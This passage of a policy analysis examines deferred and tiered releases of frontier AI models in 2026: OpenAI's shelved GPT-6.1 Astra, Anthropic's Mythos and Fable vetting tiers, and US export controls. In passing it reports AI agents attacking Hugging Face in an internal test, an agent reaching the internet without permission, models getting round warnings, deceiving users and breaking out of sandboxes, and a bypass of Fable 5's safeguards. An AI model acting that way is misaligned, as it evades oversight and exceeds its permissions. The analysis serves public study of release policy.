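| Failures in a stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
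| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

These figures, from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, show that the new Sol behaved much better than the old one but still worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released a model that improved on its predecessor and shelved one that was worse than its predecessor in important respects. If OpenAI decides releases by comparing each model with its predecessor, its standard depends partly on how badly the last model in each line behaved.

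The shelving deferred a product, but OpenAI kept the capability and hoped to build future GPT-6 models from the same base. Holding back a product also does little about accidents inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, running an internal test. OpenAI came closer to deferring a capability in a separate decision. It partially paused training of its most advanced models after an agent reached the internet without permission on 20 September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

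OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. The cancelled launch could have come on any day in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measure, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, OpenAI tightened its limits on dangerous cybersecurity requests. It also said the model was its first public release to reach the "High" level in its assessment of whether AI can speed up AI research.

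The delay was useful if OpenAI spent it correcting the faults it had found. One could check this by comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 on the same tests of honesty and scope. A higher score for office work wouldn't show that the faults had been corrected, because GPT-6.1 was also more capable than the model before it.

### What the delays bought

| Deferral | Time gained | What the developer did with it | Who moved first instead | Did the developer release later? |
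|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Six months before a public copy; nine before the full release | Studied misuse, bias and detection with four partners | Students at Brown, then developers of larger models | Yes, in full |
| LaMDA | 18 months from announcement to ChatGPT | Internal work and a small public trial | Character.AI and OpenAI | Yes, in Bard |
| Claude | "A few months", according to Amodei | Safety research | OpenAI | Yes, after ChatGPT |
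| Voice Engine | Little for voice cloning in general; over two and a half years for OpenAI's version | Tested uses with partners and added proof of consent | ElevenLabs and others, who were already selling | Partly, to approved customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to seven weeks | Investigated the faults | Nobody could release the same model | Not that version; GPT-6.2 followed |

Developers have usually gained weeks or months before releasing the model or a better one. In the first three cases, a competitor ended the wait by removing the main reason for it. The delay was most useful when the developer had a specific task to complete. OpenAI could finish a study of GPT-2's text in a few months, but getting society to adapt depended on banks, voters and many others who had not committed to doing anything.

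Voice Engine is an exception because OpenAI still restricts the copying of real voices, long after competitors began selling that function to the public. OpenAI could keep the restriction because the function was a small part of a growing business. Leahy's decision not to publish his copy of GPT-2 is another exception, and suggests that one developer's caution can persuade someone else. Persuading him achieved little, however, because the Brown students weren't persuaded and published their own copy.

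GPT-6.1 Astra is different because competitors could not defeat the purpose of the delay. Withholding a model that deceives its users protects them from that model, whatever other companies sell. Withholding a capability that people could misuse does little if they can get it from another company. Deferral should therefore work better against a model's own defects than against misuse of a capability that several companies have.

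### Why prevented harm is hard to see

These cases may understate what deferral has achieved, because harms it prevented cannot be counted. After nine months, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. This could be because the model was fairly harmless, because the delay prevented misuse, or because skilled groups misused it unnoticed. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that several governments had experimented with the model.

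The more effectively a deferral prevents misuse, the less the absence of misuse shows about whether the deferral was necessary. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that people would visibly misuse it if they could get it. If the developer releases it at once and nobody misuses it, the observer can conclude that it was harmless. If the developer withholds it and the restriction works perfectly, nobody misuses it whether or not it is dangerous, so the observer's estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the restriction would fail to stop misuse of a dangerous model half the time, seeing no misuse lowers the estimate to one in three.

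No large disinformation campaign that relied on GPT-2 came to light after the full model's release in November 2019, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated its danger. But the company could not have known this in February 2019, so the outcome doesn't show that it was wrong to check.

The commercial losses from waiting are easier to see than the benefits. Amodei can point to the consumer market that Anthropic lost, but nobody can identify an accident that its restraint prevented. A company that judges its past deferrals by their visible results will therefore tend to undervalue them, and its investors may do the same.

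A developer can leave better evidence by saying in advance what would change its plans. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the full GPT-2 within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. Neither did, so anyone could see that the company had kept to its stated conditions, although it had not said how much misuse would have stopped the release.

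## What did Anthropic and its rivals sell after Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would release such models more widely only with better safeguards. Nine weeks later it said it had them, and put such a model on general sale. By November it had cut the price by about two-thirds, and individual bug hunters could apply for a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Google were running similar schemes for security professionals.

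Anthropic and its rivals were offering a general model that writes software, analyses documents and does most other office work. They were also offering that model's full hacking ability, which they block for ordinary customers and unblock for people they have approved. Access to the general model and access to its full hacking ability changed in different ways.

### From Glasswing to general sale

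Anthropic gave its first users up to $100 million in credits under Project Glasswing. It planned to try its new safeguards first on a model from its less capable Opus line, where a failure would do less harm.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". On the same day it launched Claude Mythos 5 for existing users of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted.

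Anthropic probably accepted a less demanding standard rather than solving the problem in a week. On 2 June it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to be strong, but they were not precise. They used classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse, to pass requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, sometimes when the request was harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

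Anthropic did have new evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The company thought it was probably impossible to prevent such techniques completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

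All of this evidence could have been gathered without Glasswing, whose vetted users had no wish to attack anyone. Glasswing showed that the model was useful to defenders, and the restriction gave Anthropic time to build and test its classifiers. The company could have spent the same nine weeks on that work without giving the model to anyone, but defenders would then have had to wait too.

| Date in 2026 | General model | Version with fewer cyber safeguards | Price per million input / output tokens |
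|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations | $25 / $125 after credits |
| 2 June | None | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more | $25 / $125 after credits |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for existing Mythos Preview users | $10 / $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners | $10 / $50 (Fable) |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for verified organisations and individuals | $8 / $40 |

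The launch of Fable 5 also ended most of Anthropic's financial sacrifice. Before the launch, the company gave up general sales of its best model for 63 days. Since then, it has mainly given up business from customers whose work the safeguards block. The exception was a suspension of nearly three weeks under US export controls, which Willison (2026) says began on 12 June.

### A price cut of 68 per cent

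Input and output prices both fell by 60 per cent in June, then by 20 per cent of the June price in November, a total fall of 68 per cent from April. If a security team had the model read 10 million tokens of code and write 1 million tokens of findings, the job would have cost $375 at the April price, $150 in June and $120 in November.

Long jobs may have become cheaper still. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic kept Fable's base price the same but began charging 75 per cent less when the model refers back to material it has already processed. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would save about 25 per cent on a typical workload and up to about 45 per cent on some complex ones.

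Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token, so approved customers pay nothing extra for Mythos's fewer safeguards. The need for approval now limits who uses Mythos far more than the price does. Fable is sold much like other software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it as available on the company's paid plans for individuals and businesses, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Fewer blocked requests

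Customers of the general model also met fewer refusals. iClarified reports that Anthropic estimated the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 would intervene about 60 per cent less often per session. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in November the company recorded a further fall of about 55 per cent in all blocks, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 per cent and biology blocks down about 40 per cent. If the two cyber figures measure the same thing, about 16 of every 100 cyber interruptions in June would still have happened in November.

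Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The fall in blocks cannot confirm this, because most blocked requests may have been harmless. If a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, 20 of them malicious, and the developer then adjusts it to block only 400, those 400 could include all 20 malicious requests or none of them.

| | Harmless requests stopped | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests let through |
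|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| After, if the classifier is more accurate | 380 | 20 | 0 |
| After, if it is equally lax with everyone | 392 | 8 | 12 |

Blocks fall by 60 per cent in both cases, but only the second makes the model more dangerous. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many malicious requests the old and new classifiers stopped in the same test. Anthropic had given one piece of relevant evidence in September when, according to The Free Press Journal, it said it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1.

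The safeguards also allow ordinary customers considerable help with security. Anthropic lets every user of its general models review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, although the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to prove a flaw is exploitable. This separates finding flaws from exploiting them only roughly, because anyone can download open-source code that thousands of companies run and describe it as their own.

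Anthropic has loosened some other conditions and tightened others. In June, it required customers to let it keep all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. By November, some eligible customers could use the models without this retention, while the company tested a system that monitors data kept on the customer's own infrastructure. From December, approved security users face stricter rules for protecting their accounts.

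### Who gets the unblocked model

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The 50 or so organisations from April were a small fraction of these, and Anthropic set about reaching the rest in two ways.

One approach was to sell the model's findings without access to the model. From 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, lists the flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. A Claude Security customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. This restricted access is close to what Shevlane meant by a keycard that opens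 only some rooms. Anthropic was also working with security firms to build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

The second was to approve more people for direct use. Anthropic already ran a free Cyber Verification Program that reduced the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

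| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | 25 | None |

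The lowest tier is open to independent researchers and bug hunters on an ordinary paid plan. They submit government photo ID, may have to take a selfie, and describe their work. Red teams, which attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, need evidence such as professional accreditation or a record of past work. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the top tier, and is moving the Glasswing members into it.

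Anthropic has made the less dangerous abilities the most widely available and restricted exploit development to organisations. It bans extortion, election interference and attacks that knock services offline on all tiers. But in a two-day review, it is easier to establish who somebody is than what they intend to do.

The expansion fits a precedent based on defenders' need for good tools, since Anthropic now includes employees who regularly do security work alongside other duties. Checking applicants is already a burden, and high demand means that reviews for the middle tier are taking more than two weeks. If Volokh's argument about administration costs applies here, this burden could lead Anthropic to simplify its checks, although so far it has asked for more evidence in the higher tiers.

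### OpenAI's route to the same arrangement

OpenAI's vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, predates Glasswing. It launched in February alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to TestingCatalog. Willison writes that users could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID and then face fewer obstacles in security work.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it also extended Trusted Access to thousands of people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists "democratized access" among the programme's principles. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive tier at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so the two companies differed less over their most dangerous tools than over how many people should get some kind of special access.

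| Date in 2026 | General model | Version for approved security users | Who could use that version at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | The same model with fewer obstacles | People who verified their identity |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5, released two weeks earlier | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Participants in a limited preview |
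| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users of the Daybreak Red tier |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Astra, released from September | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of Daybreak Red customers |

From May onwards, OpenAI released the general model first and the permissive version later. Anthropic did the reverse with Mythos Preview, giving it to defenders two months before the public could buy a restricted version. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as already giving developers and security teams powerful cyber capabilities through Trusted Access when GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared.

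In May, OpenAI grouped its cyber tools under the name Daybreak. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing. In August, OpenAI renamed the upper two levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The rate depended heavily on the user's tier.

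| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes OpenAI's filters around the model, but the model still refuses almost all of these requests. Only Red users get a model trained to comply. The test, which OpenAI designed, measures whether the model complies, so it provides little evidence of how well the attacks would work.

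The rise from 57.3 to 95 per cent matters for the argument about legitimisation because OpenAI made the newer model more compliant partly in response to security researchers' complaints about refusals. These researchers had become customers with a stake in the tool. They may well have been right, because a tester who cannot write an exploit may be unable to prove that a flaw is serious. But they reported inconvenience, which is not evidence that the extra compliance was safe. OpenAI did add protections at the same time, such as requiring individual users to have hardware security keys from September.

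### When OpenAI and Google held back a general model

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, a general model, in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after warning of the problem, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's delay was longer but also ended with a public model that blocks such requests.

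OpenAI was more cautious with the version built for attack work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of approved Daybreak Red customers, but planned to give it to all Red customers within weeks. The company was also letting more organisations and individual researchers try Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

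Google had previously promoted a small, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. On 30 September it announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. By early November, Shao reports, it was also offering Argon without cyber guardrails to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program.

### Did restriction become a norm?

All three companies give their least restricted cyber model only to users they have vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI also combine identity checks, access tiers, monitoring and account security in much the same way. A researcher who wants help with an exploit from either company has to apply for access.

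Glasswing only partly explains the move to tiered access. OpenAI was already checking identities in February, and by August it had separate tiers for defensive and offensive work. Anthropic introduced similar tiers in October and opened the lowest one to individuals. This sequence suggests that Anthropic followed OpenAI at least as much as the reverse. Glasswing may have influenced the timing of GPT-5.4-Cyber and made a cautious start look normal, but the companies could also have reached similar solutions because they faced the same problem.

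Adopting the norm also cost developers relatively little, because a developer that can block dangerous requests keeps most of its market and only has to vet the remaining users. Keeping those checks while a competitor sells the same abilities to anyone would be more impressive, and OpenAI did that with voice cloning.

Anthropic's rivals hardly copied its decision to withhold the general model, which was the more striking part of the April announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, although the model's cyber abilities were close to those of Mythos Preview on some tests. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's delay of Astra, which lasted only about four weeks, and Google's restricted start with Argon. Even Anthropic gave up the practice, launching the general and restricted versions of models 5, 5.1 and 5.2 together.

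### Did it become a premium product?

If developers were using restriction to create a luxury product, they would probably charge more for it. Mythos Preview fitted this description for a while. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts its price at five times that of Anthropic's Opus models, and the price of Fable 5 at launch at twice that of Opus. Some of the premium may have reflected the cost of running a large model, and the credits meant that many early users paid little.

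Since June the unblocked model has cost the same as the blocked one, and Anthropic has described its verification programme as free. This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic charges extra to remove safeguards. The general model cost more than Opus, and ordinary customers paid the higher price for better coding and analysis.

Anthropic could benefit commercially from restricted access without charging more for it. Red Team Access requires an Enterprise plan or an Anthropic API account, so a security team that wants it has to become a business customer. Claude Security charges normal token rates for Mythos scans, and every scan uses a lot of tokens. Security vendors that build Mythos into their products will also find it harder to switch suppliers.

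OpenAI has been more open about its commercial aims. Shao describes the cyber models as part of a push to sell to large companies, for which OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the cybersecurity industry. GPT-6 Cyber was the company's fourth cyber model of the year. The consultancy Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would almost double to $51.3 billion in 2026. Companies competing for that money have good reason to keep a vetted tier whether or not it protects anyone, and to admit as many paying customers as they can plausibly vet.

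The vetted tier has therefore become an ordinary product line for large customers, at least at OpenAI. This supports part of the critics' case, since sales staff and customers now have an interest in keeping and widening the tier. But the same interest could help preserve the checks, because a security firm that has proved its credentials gains no advantage over less scrupulous competitors if they can get the same tool without doing so.

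### Was general sale the plan from the start?

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, which seemed to contradict its hope of offering such models at scale. Readers could easily miss that hope. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release. This was true of Mythos Preview, though the company had already set a price for its partners.

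Both statements turned out to be true. The preview never went on general sale, and Fable 5 gave the public a model of the same class. In August, Anthropic said its goal had "always been to expand" this kind of defence to as many defenders as it safely could. The April announcement largely supports that claim, which might otherwise look like an attempt to make the company's decisions seem consistent in hindsight.

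For the general model, Glasswing looks more like a step towards a sale that Anthropic had announced in advance than like the start of a slippery slope. As the Chinese policy experiments showed, it is misleading to credit a pilot with an outcome its sponsor already wanted. Anthropic stated its aim on the day it announced Glasswing, though some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Without Glasswing, it might have sold the model at the same time, or earlier and with weaker safeguards.

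In April, however, Anthropic did not say how strong the safeguards had to be, so in June nobody outside the company could check whether it had met its own condition. They could have checked if Anthropic had published a standard before the tests, such as a maximum success rate for outside attackers. A published standard would also have shown whether Anthropic relaxed its requirements between 2 and 9 June or finished its work.

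Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it had decided not to release the model generally because of its large increase in capabilities. Anyone with a paid plan can now use Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, the model Anthropic calls its most capable for cybersecurity. Capability alone is no longer a reason to withhold a model if the developer believes its classifiers work. If the classifiers fail, far more people will have access to the underlying abilities than in April.

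The plan for unblocked access was vaguer. In its April announcement, Anthropic included cybersecurity among the purposes for which users would one day deploy these models at scale, and mentioned a future verification programme for professionals whose work the safeguards affected. It did not say that individuals would be able to use a Mythos model with reduced safeguards within six months, or set a limit on how far that access might spread. The programme's terms now let Anthropic withdraw access from a customer that breaks the rules, but they do not commit the company to stop admitting new customers if misuse increases.

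## Did the demonstrations lead governments to act?

Anthropic's terms for Mythos bind its customers far more than they bind Anthropic, but a government can bind the developer too. The US government reacted to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Over the next three months, officials warned the banks, planned a scheme for early government access, forced two of Anthropic's models offline and held back one of OpenAI's. They lifted the restrictions on both companies' models within three weeks.

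| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Did this limit the capability? | Did it set terms for selling it? | Did it secure government access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Warned the heads of large banks about Mythos Preview | No | No | No |
| 2 June | Ordered a voluntary scheme for early access | No | Only by helping to choose early users | Yes, from developers that agree |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, for 18 days | Yes, for foreign users | No |
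| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Yes, for about two weeks | Yes, by approving the first customers | Officials saw what it could do before launch |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls of 12 June, with conditions | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, to some future models |
| 29 September | Signed an accord with six companies | No | No | No |

### From a warning to a draft order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the bank executives at the Treasury on 7 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources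 Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Anthropic announced Mythos the same day the meeting took place, so Bessent and Powell had probably heard about it privately beforehand.

By early May the White House was discussing whether the government should have a say over releases. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Hassett went further, telling an interviewer that developers should release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an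 FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

Hassett's version would have let the government refuse a model, while first access would only let it use the model sooner. Officials were also looking for a way round the government's ban on Anthropic so agencies could use Mythos. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

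Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

### First in the queue

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

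The scheme assumes that a developer will start with a restricted release. It gives the government access first and gives officials a say in who gets access next, but it sets no test that a model must pass before the public can buy it. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the goal as rapid deployment of the "best and safest tech".

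The resemblance to Project Glasswing was probably not a coincidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says that the company had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order, which means the work began about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Officials had good reason to consult the people who knew the model best, but Anthropic also had an interest in a scheme that matched what it was already doing.

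### Two models go offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

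Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no developer could launch a new model if one narrow weakness in the safeguards was enough to justify a recall.

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that such a risk has some factual basis,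 given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using this ground to restrict foreigners from every country.

It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The customer sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

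Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access might give away some of the technology because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

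Members of Congress also had questions about the order. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called it an apparently significant new use of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of those controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

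Commerce's action did not strictly contradict the order Trump had signed ten days earlier, because that order states only that its own section does not authorise licensing, and Commerce relied on other laws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical think-tank article, nevertheless calls the action a "stark contradiction" of the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for the new scheme would still have noticed what had happened to Anthropic.

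### The terms for getting them back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls still applied to everyone else. Fable 5 remained offline.

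The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense only if officials trusted a list of users more than Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in April, a parallel Bove also noticed.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three undertakings by Anthropic from a letter seen by Reuters: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

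As its part of the arrangement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to lend staff for the tests, give government researchers computing power, and tell officials promptly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. According to Bove, Anthropic had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might worry that the government could switch off its products at any time.

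Anthropic also added a stricter filter, which blocked the reported technique but also more harmless requests. However, the company was promising far fewer interruptions by September. The more lasting results were the government's early access and its threat to act again.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed to secure its own AI sovereignty. France and Japan reasoned similarly about American nuclear fuel in the 1970s. If Europe builds equivalent models, the American controls will have helped to spread the capability.

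### The request to OpenAI

*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 June, reports that OpenAI showed the government what the new models could do and explained its launch plans. The government then asked, but did not order, the company to begin with a small group of partners, and OpenAI told officials who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government was approving access customer by customer, and calls this the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

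OpenAI agreed but said the process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It also said its flagship model, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

For 12 days, officials limited who could use the model and chose its first customers. They published no standard for the model to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody learned something about its safety in that time or the government simply became more comfortable with it. The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but it came just after Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks.

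The Center for American Progress calls the combination of order and request a "de facto" licensing system. The description fits June and early July well. It is less clear whether it fits later releases, because the government can threaten a developer without having a settled rule for when it will do so.

### A framework nobody can read and an accord nobody can enforce

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. Until outsiders can read the framework, they cannot check how the government selects trusted partners or whether the framework would ever delay a sale.

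On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The controls should cover biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. None of the layers deals with who may use a dangerous capability, how soon the government should get it, or when a developer should withhold it.

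Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

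The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Members of Congress have introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. But there is little sign of a binding rule in the United States, the EU or the UK that refers to restricted release. The EU's early response to Mythos was to seek help from its developer, Anthropic. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) reports that the EU was in contact with the company about having European banks tested for vulnerabilities.

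### Showing officials without releasing anything

Developers and research groups can also show officials what a model does without giving anyone access to it. The evidence that this changes policy is thin, and most of it concerns developers.

The clearest case is GPT-5.6, because OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and they asked for a limit before it went on sale. The Amazon report had an even larger effect, since Commerce acted within three days of Fable 5's launch. Amazon was also a Glasswing partner, and its report concerned the safeguards on a product already on the market. In both cases officials had an immediate decision to make and some power to enforce it.

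In April, some members of the House Homeland Security Committee said that a demonstration had made regulation feel more urgent. They were describing their own reaction soon after an alarming session, and none of them is known to have changed a vote or a draft bill because of it. The effect of the classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff is harder still to assess, because outsiders don't know what the staff saw.

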